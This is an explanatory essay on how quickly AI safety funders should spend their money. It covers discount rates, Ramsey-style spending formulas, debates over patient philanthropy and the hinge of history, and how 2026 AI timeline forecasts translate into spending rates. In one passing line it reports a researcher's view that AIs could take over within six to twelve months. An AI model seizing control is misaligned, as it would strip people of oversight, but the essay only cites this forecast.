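# How fast AI safety funders should spend: patient giving and uncertain AI timelines

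## What a spending rate is and why AI timelines matter to it

A funder with $1 billion for AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, has to decide how much to grant this year and how much to leave invested. Its spending rate is the share of its remaining assets that it spends in a year. If it grants $50 million of the $1 billion, its rate is 5%, the legal minimum for American foundations. *When should an effective altruist donate?*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, notes that people tend to think it sensible for a foundation to spend little more than that. Foundations spend 5% to 9% a year on average, according to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, quoted in Africa Jobs Fund's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy in Africa*.

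Advice to AI safety donors varies far more widely. In a 2026 draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, put the figure at 30% to 50%. The $1 billion funder would therefore give either $50 million or $300–500 million over a little more than three years. The dispute is mostly about what money will be able to do around the arrival of transformative AI, AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so a funder works with a timeline, which is a probability distribution over possible arrival years. For example, a funder might put a 20% chance on arrival by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

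### The basic terms, and some arithmetic

Money the funder does not grant keeps earning a return. The real return is the yearly growth left after inflation, so an investment that gains 8% while prices rise 3% has a real return of roughly 5%. MacAskill puts the real return on American shares over the past century at about 7% a year, but he expects less in future.

The funder would never grant anything if only investment returns mattered, and it would grant the whole $1 billion today if its only concern were delay. It doesn't grant everything at once because grants have diminishing returns. The first $10 million of a year's grants goes to the strongest proposals, but by the time the funder has granted $200 million, it is supporting work it would have rejected in a year when it granted less. Spreading the money over many years does more good when the value of an extra dollar falls steeply like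 this, but when that value hardly falls, the funder can grant nearly everything in whichever year is best.

The discount rate is how much less a funder values spending for each year it is delayed. One reason to discount is pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later. Moral philosophers mostly reject this. MacAskill argues that hiding a bomb that will kill a child in a hundred years seems no less wrong than hiding one that will kill a child next week. A better reason to discount is the risk that war, collapse or AI itself could make the money worthless.

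Estimates of the rate depend heavily on which risks they include. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, used 0.1% a year for the chance of human extinction. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a standard rate of 2% to cover catastrophes other than AI and the safety research that would happen without the funder. It accounts for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) separately. At 2%, a grant made ten years from now is worth about 82% as much as the same grant made today. At 5%, the highest value Cook and Corlouer tried, it is worth about 60% as much.

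If the $1 billion earns 5% a year after inflation and the funder makes its grants at the start of each year, three spending rates give the following results in today's dollars.

| Spending rate | Granted in year 1 | Granted in year 10 | Granted over ten years | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $14 million | $120 million | $1,473 million |
| 5% | $50 million | $49 million | $494 million | $975 million |
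| 20% | $200 million | $42 million | $1,031 million | $175 million |

A funder that spends 5% of its fund each year grants about what the fund earns, so the fund almost holds its size. A funder that spends 20% a year grants more than its original fortune within the decade, but by the tenth year its annual grants are smaller than those of the 5% funder.

Timelines matter because they determine which spending rate in the table looks like a mistake in hindsight. Suppose transformative AI arrives at the end of year ten and money can do nothing more for safety after that. The 1% funder will have spent $120 million and have almost $1.5 billion left unused, while the 20% funder will have $175 million left. If transformative AI takes thirty years instead, the 20% funder will have about $5 million left just before the most important event in its field, and the 1% funder will have $3.2 billion. A funder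 has to pick a rate this year without knowing when transformative AI will arrive. People also disagree about whether money would stop being useful at that point.

### What makes a later dollar better or worse

The simplest reason to wait is that invested money can grow. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia on condition that the money grow for 200 years. In 1990, Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020). This is a clear example of patient philanthropy, which means investing now to give a larger sum later. Donors who hold shares in AI companies hope to gain more in less time, though they can also lose a great deal. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years.

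A donor who waits also gets better knowledge, much of it free, because other people keep doing research in the meantime. Most of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed thought that ten years of such learning would raise the value of a later gift more than anything else would, and many saw a meaningful chance of a more than tenfold increase. The survey was about long-term giving in general, however, and Founders Pledge warns that its sample and method had important limitations. Donors also learn some things only by spending, such as by paying for a study or backing a new organisation.

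Better opportunities may also appear, such as a new technique or a new organisation. MacAskill calls the strategy of waiting for them "watch then pounce", and he uses a toy example to show that it can be better than giving now even when opportunities are getting worse on average. In the example, the best grant available today has a value of 1, which shrinks by 20% a year. Each year there is also a 10% chance that a grant worth 2 appears. After seven years the chance that one has appeared is 52%, so waiting for it has an expected value of 1.04, slightly more than giving at once. The example leaves out interest and assigns no value to the cases where no such grant appears. A funder with a short timeline may also not have seven years to wait.

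New tools are the reason most specific to AI. Organisations today grow slowly because hiring is slow. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson say that AI systems able to replace human workers would remove that limit, so money could buy large amounts of research directly. They are referring to the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities advance very quickly.

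But transformative AI might arrive before the funder has spent the money. ScienceMon (2025), a biologist who gives to global health, raised this worry on a forum for donors in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*. If superintelligence goes horribly, ScienceMon wrote, nobody will be left to give in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help very badly. One commenter replied that AI would displace most human labour, which would make savings more valuable and leave many people in need, while Cook, the co-author of the spending model, guessed that capital would probably be of no use. Forethought's speakers deny that AGI is a hard deadline for spending.

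A dollar saved for later will also do less good if many donors arrive in the meantime with a lot of money, because they will fund the best opportunities first. Manifund adds that the donors most convinced about AI already own AI shares. If one funder's investments grow tenfold, everyone else's may too, leaving that funder's share of the total unchanged.

Saving to give later also risks losing control of the money. A donor may save with good intentions and later, through weakness of will, keep the savings. A donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the tax deduction immediately and lets the grants be made later, prevents this because it can pay only charities. It does not prevent value drift, in which a person or institution gradually moves away from its original aims. Whether a change of values is a loss depends on how it came about. MacAskill would defer to a future self who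 had reflected carefully, but would distrust one whose views had softened as their income rose. Founders Pledge judged these risks, taken together, the least influential factor in its estimates, since a well-designed fund can guard against most of them.

The last drawback of waiting is that the field misses out on growth. Field-building is spending that recruits, trains and organises people who will work on AI safety later, and it can compound much as an investment does. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. By its own lowest estimate, it raised $6 for top charities per dollar it received. Organisations also need time to work out what to do, which extra money can't easily replace. Manifund adds that they must build internal trust and outside legitimacy before they can use large sums well.

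AI timelines affect nearly all of these considerations, but in different directions. If transformative AI is close, there are fewer years for interest to build up or for a rare opportunity to appear, which weakens the reasons to wait. A new recruit would also have less time to become a senior researcher, which weakens one of the reasons to spend now. Money would be able to buy AI labour sooner, so a funder that wants to save some for that purpose would not need to hold it for long.

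### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Cook and Corlouer ask how fast all AI safety funders together should spend. They model a single imaginary funder who controls all the money for AI risk, which they estimated at $4 billion in 2022, when they thought actual spending was 1% to 3% of that a year. An answer to their question covers total spending but not which funders should do it.

The main funders are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the OpenAI Foundation, and the founders and staff of Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has drawn most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. OpenAI says its foundation will fund AI model safety, among other things. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that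 Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Ransohoff's essay, as quoted by Africa Jobs Fund, put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic donors at about $370 billion in May 2026, for causes of every kind.

The best spending rate for one funder depends on what the others spend, and it can be very different from the best rate for all funders together. Imagine that all AI safety funders hold $10 billion between them and that the best joint rate is 10%, or $1 billion this year. If the others plan to grant $900 million, our $1 billion funder can reach that total by granting $100 million, a rate of 10%. If they plan to grant only $400 million, it would have to grant $600 million, a rate of 60%. If they plan to grant $1 billion or more, it has a reason to grant nothing this year and save its money. So a low rate at one foundation may be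 a mistake, or it may be a sensible response to fast spending by others.

Differences in patience strengthen the effect. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studied funders who pay for the same public good but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the patient funders spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders in these cases gain an advantage by moving first.

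Funders already adjust their spending to how much they expect others to give. In November 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, committed a further $3.5 billion to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explained that the two funders expect much more funding to arrive soon, and want to pay for good programmes while these are still cheap and give grantees time to grow. Although this money is for global health, the same reasoning could apply to other causes.

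A small donor mainly has to decide in which year a gift would do the most good. Someone with $10,000 cannot use up the best opportunities in a field, so diminishing returns give them little reason to spread the gift over several years. Advice on when to give differs by author and may have shifted over time. Founders Pledge built its 2020 analysis around a donor with $1 million, called investing to give a very promising strategy for individuals, and said that its recommendations became less valid for budgets above $100 million. In 2026 Forethought reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors than for large ones. One couple took $72,000 out of savings in 2025 and donated about $142,000 because they think this is a critical window for keeping very powerful AI from being disastrous (jefftk 2026, *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*).

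## The case for investing now and giving later

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson told an audience in Berkeley to invest their charity money and give it away later, preferably just before they died. He argued that investments had earned more than the growth rate for 3,000 years and seemed likely to continue to, according to a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does anyone give money to charity efficiently?* (2013). The economist Philip Trammell has since developed the idea much further. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), he concluded that, on standard assumptions, a patient donor should usually keep most of the money invested.

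The case rests on five claims:

- People who live later matter as much as people alive now.
- Markets pay investors partly because other people are impatient.
- Humanity keeps learning how to do good.
- Opportunities to do good do not get worse faster than the money grows.
- The fund survives and keeps its aims.

The claim about learning strengthens the case for waiting but isn't essential to it. If any of the other claims is badly wrong, the case is much weaker.

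### Getting paid for other people's impatience

At 7% a year after inflation, invested money roughly doubles every decade and grows about a thousandfold in a century. Trammell said in a podcast episode on patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) that any reason for spending now has to outweigh that growth. But the growth overstates the gain from waiting, because helping people may also become more expensive.

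Hanson first held that giving later was better only if investment returns exceeded economic growth. In *If More Now, Less Later*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he decided that returns only had to be positive, provided that people's needs stay as strong as they are today. He reasoned that someone who saves a dollar gives up medicine, exercise or a new skill that might also have helped them later, so they must expect the saved dollar to help them more. Hanson argued that recipients of charity would also gain more later from a donor who invested for them, unless they save nothing and borrow all they can. He accepted that a donor should give now if worthy recipients are running out, or if we live at a time of unusual need or danger, as many AI safety donors believe we do.

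*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell 2018), where RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", gave a different condition. Suppose investments return 7% a year, and ordinary investors value a benefit 2% less for each year they have to wait. The other 5% compensates them for the fact that a dollar will do less for them next year, mainly because they will be richer. A patient donor earns the full 7% while the cost of helping people rises by only 5%, so waiting a year does about 2% more good. Over a century the gain is about sevenfold, far less than a thousandfold but still large.

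The cost of helping some groups may rise by more than 5% a year for a while, as in poor countries that are catching up with rich ones. Trammell argues that this cannot last forever, because the donor can always give to ordinary investors, whose welfare gets more expensive at only 5% a year. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if a fund grows at 4.4% a year while people get 2% richer, then after 279 years the fund is 165,000 times larger and investors in rich countries are 250 times richer. By his calculation, giving those investors the money would do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He does not recommend doing this. The example only puts a limit on how long catch-up growth can justify giving now, and it assumes that extra money always helps the rich at least a little and that benefits to the badly off carry no extra moral weight.

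Investors may not really be impatient. A commenter on the 2018 post noted that financial advisers ask clients how much risk they can tolerate, not how impatient they are. Trammell replied that the most likely flaw in his argument was that people may demand high returns because future payoffs are uncertain, but he still thought the evidence favoured real impatience. If the return is a payment for risk, a patient donor gains nothing from patience alone, because the donor has to bear that risk too.

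Trammell's 2% gain also disappears for donors who share the market's impatience. In a forum discussion titled *Phil Trammell*, he agreed that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if ethics includes pure time preference, or if our duties to future generations are weak. MacAskill believes in weighing everyone's interests equally, but he argues that donors who are unsure about ethics should lean a little towards people alive today. Some plausible moral views give extra weight to people we have a special relationship with, such as fellow citizens, while almost no one thinks that strangers deserve extra weight.

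### The best spending rate for a single funder

Even if waiting is worthwhile, a funder still has to decide how much to grant each year. The essay *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* uses a model that the mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928, in a form the essay credits to Trammell. In the model, a single funder supports the whole cause, earns a constant real return r on its investments, and discounts the future at a constant rate δ.

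The model also includes a parameter, η, that sets how quickly returns diminish. Economists commonly write the value of spending c in a year as c^(1−η)/(1−η), or as the logarithm of c when η is 1. One more dollar is then worth c^(−η). If the funder doubles its yearly spending, the value of an extra dollar falls by half when η is 1 and by three quarters when η is 2.

Under the best plan, the funder cannot do more good by moving a dollar from one year to another. A dollar granted now is worth c(0)^(−η). A dollar invested for t years becomes e^(rt) dollars, each worth c(t)^(−η), and the funder marks the total down by e^(−δt) for the delay. The two must be equal:

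c(0)^(−η) = e^((r−δ)t) × c(t)^(−η)

Solving for c(t) shows that grants should grow at a steady yearly rate g:

c(t) = c(0) × e^(gt), where g = (r − δ)/η

This rearranges the Ramsey equation, ρ = δ + ηg, which Kelleher and Wagner (2018) use for climate damages, and replaces their discount rate on consumption, ρ, with the investment return r.

The starting level of grants follows from the size of the fund, W. All grants, discounted back to today at the rate r, have to add up to W. Grants that grow at g and are discounted at r have a total present value of c(0)/(r − g), as long as r is larger than g. The share of the fund to spend in the first year is therefore:

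c(0)/W = r − g = (rη − r + δ)/η

The fund and the grants then grow at the same rate, so the share stays the same every year.

Suppose r is 5% and δ is 0.5%. Trammell tentatively guesses that a foundation built to last also has a 0.5% chance each year of losing its money or its aims.

| η | Best spending rate | Yearly growth of grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75% | 2.25% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | −4% (impossible) | 9% |

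A $1 billion funder would start by granting $27.5 million a year if η is 2, but only $5 million if η is 1. After about 76 years, the fund that started with smaller grants would be giving more each year than the other. Both starting rates, 2.75% and 0.5%, are well below the 5% that American law requires of foundations.

When η is 1, the formula reduces to δ, so the return on investments has no effect on the spending rate. Suppose the funder sets aside a share s of today's fund for year t. By then it has grown to s × W × e^(rt), and the logarithm of that amount is ln s + ln W + rt. The return adds rt whatever the share, so it doesn't affect which share is best. A higher return makes saved money go further, but it also makes the funder richer later, so an extra dollar matters less then. These effects cancel exactly when η is 1. When η is 2, the second effect is stronger, so raising the return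 from 5% to 7% raises the best spending rate from 2.75% to 3.75%.

When η is 0.5, the formula gives a negative rate, which no funder can follow. Delaying any spending plan by a year makes each grant 5% larger and so about 2.5% more valuable, while the delay itself reduces the plan's value by only 0.5%. The delayed plan is about 2% better, and the same reasoning favours delaying it again. But a funder that delays forever does no good, so the model has no best plan. With these numbers, this problem arises whenever η is 0.9 or lower, which is only slightly below the logarithmic case of η = 1.

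Trammell faced the same paradox in his simpler argument and answered that the chance to invest at such good rates will eventually end. Someone may seize the money, or the world may become so rich that good investments run out. If nothing stops the fund before the world ends, the best plan is to keep investing until "one massive act of charity on the last day", but this requires the funder to know when that day is.

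A higher discount rate also removes the paradox. At a 5% return and an η of 0.5, a δ above 2.5% makes the spending rate positive, so a funder that adds the yearly chance of AI arrival to δ may get a very different answer. The same goes for doubts about whether the fund will survive. If η is 1, a funder that puts the yearly risk of losing the fund at 3% instead of 0.5% should spend six times as fast.

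### Whether doing good gets more expensive

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* tests the idea on cash gifts to the poor. Income at the 10th percentile worldwide grew by 2.62% a year over the last 35 years, while global stocks returned about 5.2% a year over the last 125 years. If value is logarithmic in income, a dollar given to these people does about 2.6% less good with each year of delay, but the invested gift grows by 5.2%, so waiting increases the good done by about 2.6% a year.

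Small changes in the assumptions can erase this advantage. In a comment, the post's author noted that GiveWell sometimes uses an η of 1.59 for people's income. A dollar's value to the recipients then falls by about 4.2% a year, and the advantage of waiting shrinks to 1%. The author also suggested treating a 1% yearly chance of losing the money as a one-point cut in the return, which would make waiting roughly equal to giving now.

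Cash is only a baseline, and some of the best opportunities have already gone. MacAskill puts the cost per life saved at about $27 for the campaign against smallpox and about $3,500 for bed nets against malaria. He guesses that growing wealth uses up good opportunities faster than new technology creates them. Trammell was less sure. He told Wiblin and colleagues that GiveWell had gone from recommending a malaria charity at about $3,400 per life saved to another at about $2,000. But a few years of estimates from one evaluator are weak evidence of how opportunities will change over a century.

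Learning where to give could outweigh all of this. A donor two hundred years ago could not have paid for bed nets against malaria, because nobody knew about germs. According to MacAskill, investing for thirty years at a 5% return multiplies a gift by 4.3, whereas switching from American government life-saving programmes, which cost about $7 million per life, to bed nets multiplies its effect by about 2,000. He thinks the size of the gift may be the least important factor in deciding when to give. But few donors can still make so large an improvement, and those who already give to the best charities they know of have less to gain from learning more.

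Donors who wait in order to learn more also depend on someone funding the research. In 2018 Trammell wrote that donors knew so little about the long-run effects of giving that they could only invest and wait, or perhaps fund better research into priorities. When a commenter asked whether funding that research might be better than waiting, Trammell agreed "wholeheartedly" that it might, and narrowed his argument to donors who spend money to raise welfare at around the time they spend it. Most AI safety grants are not of this kind. Trammell's 5% ceiling on rising costs is based on what investors will accept for their own future consumption, and the cost of preventing an AI catastrophe isn't tied to that.

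### Could poor recipients invest the money themselves?

A gift made today may also compound. GiveWell has suggested that the good a donation does may "earn interest", because people with more power over their lives are better able to help others. MacAskill cites studies that found yearly returns of 7% to 48% on iron roofs and 30% to 39% on unconditional cash transfers, in most cases well above what shares earn. But he denies that this is a reason to give sooner. Recipients rarely reinvest their gains in whatever does the most good, so the benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy. A later gift starts the same process with a larger sum. He makes an exception if the most profitable uses of money in poor countries are disappearing.

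Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, gives an argument that avoids this reply. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people who invest it in a global index fund at 7%, the recipients will have $8.68 trillion after a century. They will have the same amount if the donor invests the money in that fund and gives it to them a century later. The donor's patience leaves them no better off, and they have no say over the money in the meantime. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, then spending it is probably better for them. Bouchard asks whether the world's poorest people would want a foundation to take half their wealth and invest it on their behalf for twenty years.

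A commenter, groundsloth, answered that most of the people who will need help in a century do not exist yet. A donor can reach them by giving to their grandparents, but the grandparents and parents will spend part of the money first. Bouchard considers it paternalistic to withhold money for that reason. Trammell, who joined the discussion, accepted that his view overrides what recipients want. He thinks donors should serve the interests of both recipients and later generations, which calls for more patience than recipients would choose.

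The answer therefore depends on whom the donor is trying to help. If the aim is to help poor people alive today on their own terms, Bouchard's objection succeeds regardless of compound interest. If future generations count equally, recipients, like rich people, may save too little for their descendants, and a patient donor can make up the difference. But another commenter, David T, pointed out that the donor must still weigh the larger future gift against the good the money would have done for every generation in between.

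Bouchard's second argument is that saving a life may cost far more in the future. At $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million lives now. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is today, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million, and the fund's $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. Bouchard grants that this result depends heavily on how fast poor countries grow. Waiting would save more lives if the future cost were below about $4.8 million. If one large region stayed so poor that saving a life still cost $55,000, ten times today's figure, the fund could save more than 150 million lives, as long as that many people there needed saving. Trammell added that he had argued only that giving at some later date is better than giving now, not specifically in a hundred years, and that this holds until patient donors supply a large share of the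 funding.

Bouchard accepts, for the sake of both calculations, that a fund could last a century and earn a 7% return throughout. Bouchard denies that donors should be more patient than recipients and expects opportunities to get worse. Elsewhere in the discussion, Bouchard puts the chance that governments would outlaw very large patient foundations at about 100%.

The dispute is different when there are no recipients who could invest. Jason, another commenter, imagined someone in 1900 who wanted to advance gay rights. He argued that spending at once would probably have achieved little, and that the money would have done more once the culture had begun to shift. Bouchard replied that later advocacy works partly because of early advocacy, so a donor who waits is leaving others to pay for the early work. Jason thought money was often not what limited such causes early on. The same disagreement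 arises over AI safety, where a donor who waits for the field to mature is relying on someone else to build it.

### Is the present unusually influential?

Most donors who want to spend now on reducing extinction risk accept that invested money compounds, but they think money can do unusual good at present. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, examines this belief, which he traces to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He defines how influential a time is as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it.

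He needs the definition because the returns to waiting are so large. At 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in two centuries. As a share of the world economy, it grows much less, about sevenfold if returns exceed growth by one percentage point. If a funder's share is what matters, as in a political contest, the present needs to be only about seven times as influential as 2226 for spending now to be the better choice.

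MacAskill describes two reasons to think that the present might be an unusually influential time. We may be living through a period of high extinction risk that will end once humanity becomes wiser or spreads to other planets. Or we may be close to inventing a technology, most likely greater-than-human AI, that lets whoever controls it lock in their values for the rest of history. He finds these reasons strong but insufficient, and gives two arguments against the idea.

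The first argument is that we are unlikely to be living at an unusually influential time. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may live in the future. Before looking at any evidence, you would then put your chance of being among the million most influential people at one in a million trillion. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* concludes that the evidence for our special position is too weak to overcome these odds.

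Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that this calculation assumes humanity will survive, while the people who call our time decisive worry that it may not. If we are unsure how many people are still to come, we have to work out the chance of being among the million most influential people for each possible number, then average the results. Even a small chance of early extinction greatly raises that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, the average is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure.

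Even 1 in 77,000 understates how special the present is for a donor, because it is the chance for one person among billions. If this generation is the last, all of the most influential people from now on are alive today. The assumption behind the 1 in 77,000 figure also implies at least a 10% chance that now is a better time to act than any later time. Ordinary evidence about AI or pandemics could raise a 10% probability a good deal, but it could hardly change a probability of one in a million trillion.

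MacAskill also argues that people have become more influential over time and will probably continue to do so. An educated European in 1600 knew almost nothing about how to improve the distant future and held moral beliefs we now reject. He thinks we are also better placed than people were in 1920 or 1970. Mogensen objects that these examples mostly compare us with earlier people and give little evidence about whether those people were more influential than the ones before them, which a steady trend would also require.

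Mogensen also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to treat efforts to change a society's lasting values as direct spending. If investment meant anything done to benefit the distant future, nearly everything a longtermist funds would qualify. Mogensen criticizes the two arguments about influence but does not dispute the premises about investment returns and the equal importance of future people.

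*Giving later* observes that people throughout history have believed they were living at a particularly important time. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling, but it does little to counter specific evidence that a dangerous technology is close. A donor can also accept that later centuries will matter more and still spend quickly. *Patient vs urgent longtermism* tentatively agrees with Trammell about global poverty, but argues that for people focused on the long-run future, the choice depends on which grants are available. Its guess is that they should currently be spending more and saving less, whether they think the critical period is now or expect it later.

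## How an uncertain AI arrival date raises the spending rate

A funder that earns 5% a year, discounts the future at 0.5% and expects its money to stay useful should spend between 0.5% and 2.75% a year if η is between 1 and 2. Many AI safety donors expect their money to stay useful for a much shorter time. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) describes putting earnings from a tech startup into a donor-advised fund that may hold most of the money Dickens will ever donate. Dickens assumes the money will stop mattering after the singularity, a common name for runaway AI progress, and wants to give an equal amount every year until that unknown date.

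### Turning a median date into a yearly rate

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. More exactly, the chance of arrival over a short period is h multiplied by the length of the period, so at an h of 12% a year the chance in the coming month is about 1%. If h never changes, the chance that transformative AI has still not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). The median arrival date, m years away, is when this chance reaches one half:

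e^(−hm) = 1/2, so h = ln 2 / m, or about 0.693/m

A median of seven years gives an h of 9.9%, and a median of 24 years gives 2.9%. The chance that AI arrives within a year is slightly lower than h (9.4% when h is 9.9%), and the gap widens as h rises. Because the hazard is constant, if the median is seven years and AI has not arrived after seven years, the median is still seven years away.

Now suppose that money becomes useless on the day transformative AI arrives. A grant planned for year t does good only if AI has not arrived by then, so the funder multiplies its value by e^(−ht). The funder already multiplies by e^(−δt) to allow for other risks. The product is e^(−(δ+h)t), which means that h simply adds to δ. The best share of the fund to spend each year becomes:

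(rη − r + δ + h)/η

With a real return of 5%, a δ of 0.5% for everything except AI, and a seven-year median, the formula gives these results:

| η | Best spending rate without AI | Best spending rate with h = 9.9% | Yearly change in grants with h = 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75% | 7.7% | −2.7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.4% | −5.4% |
| 0.5 | −4% (impossible) | 15.8% | −10.8% |

The funder with the highest η spends fastest without AI and slowest with it. η measures how much a funder loses by spending unevenly over time, so a funder with a low η can shift its grants between years with little loss. Without AI, waiting a year gains 5% and loses 0.5%, so the low-η funder delays most of its grants. With AI, waiting a year gains 5% and loses 10.4%, so the same funder makes its grants sooner. The order switches where δ + h equals r, which here means an h of 4.5%, or a median AI arrival time of about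 15 years. At that point, every funder should spend 5% a year, whatever its η.

Nobody knows η precisely. Dickens (2021), in *Reverse-Engineering the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, cites a survey of experts on discounting with a median answer of 1.0 and a mean of 1.35, and a review that gives 1 to 4 as the defensible range. As η rises from 1 to 4, the best spending rate with a seven-year median falls only from 10.4% to 6.4%. But these estimates describe how people value their own income, and grants for AI safety research may behave differently.

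When η is 1, a funder with $1 billion would start by granting about $104 million a year instead of $5 million. It would still have about $685 million after seven years, so it accepts a 50% chance that AI arrives while at least that much is unspent. It holds the money back because AI has a 25% chance of taking more than 14 years to arrive and a 5% chance of taking more than 30.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

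Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the date when an AI system has some capability, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe mainly needs to know the date of the point of no return, but most published forecasts are about capabilities.

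The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May, gives the longest of the recent forecasts. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This milestone is demanding, and an AI used only inside a company would not meet it. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

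Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. If the experts' other 20% counts as no arrival, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40%, which lowers the constant hazard from 2.9% to 2.1%.

A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected predictions from 2,778 researchers. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. That change raised the implied hazard from 1.8% to 2.9%. The review also reports that answers to such surveys change substantially with the wording of the question.

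People who follow AI closely forecast a much earlier arrival. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

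Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why their earlier model missed this acceleration is highly preliminary. Their forecast for 2027 also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a funder that thinks a pause is possible should use a lower hazard. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

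The table converts these forecasts into constant hazards and then into spending rates, still assuming that money becomes useless on arrival.

| Forecast | Hazard rate | Best spending rate, η = 1 | Best spending rate, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts: 40% by 2050 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| The same experts: median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
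| Superforecasters: median 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Metaculus: median November 2030 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35% before 2028 | 38% | 38% | 22% |
| Lifland and colleagues: 65% before 2028 | 92% | 92% | 49% |

The highest rates need some care to interpret because they apply continuously to whatever money remains. A funder with an η of 1 would grant about 33% of its fund in the first year if it followed the second-to-last row, and about 62% if it followed the last row.

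There is good evidence that panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every non-physical occupation, so its panel could have underestimated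 progress in mathematics and still be right that AGI by that definition is far away.

Timelines have also lengthened at times. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked well-known forecasters who use similar definitions. During 2025, several of them moved to later dates, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, Lifland expected AI to take over research as well as coding in 2027. A funder that recalculated its spending rate after each update would have changed its budget several times in two years.

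### If money is still useful afterwards

In 2020, Dickens estimated that AI should add between 0.1% and 2.97% a year to a donor's discount rate. The upper figure was based on a Metaculus forecast at the time, which gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2043, and on the assumption that AGI would certainly make money useless, by causing either extinction or such abundance that nobody needed help. The lower figure included only the risk of extinction, and was based on a published estimate that put the risk from AI at up to 10% over a century.

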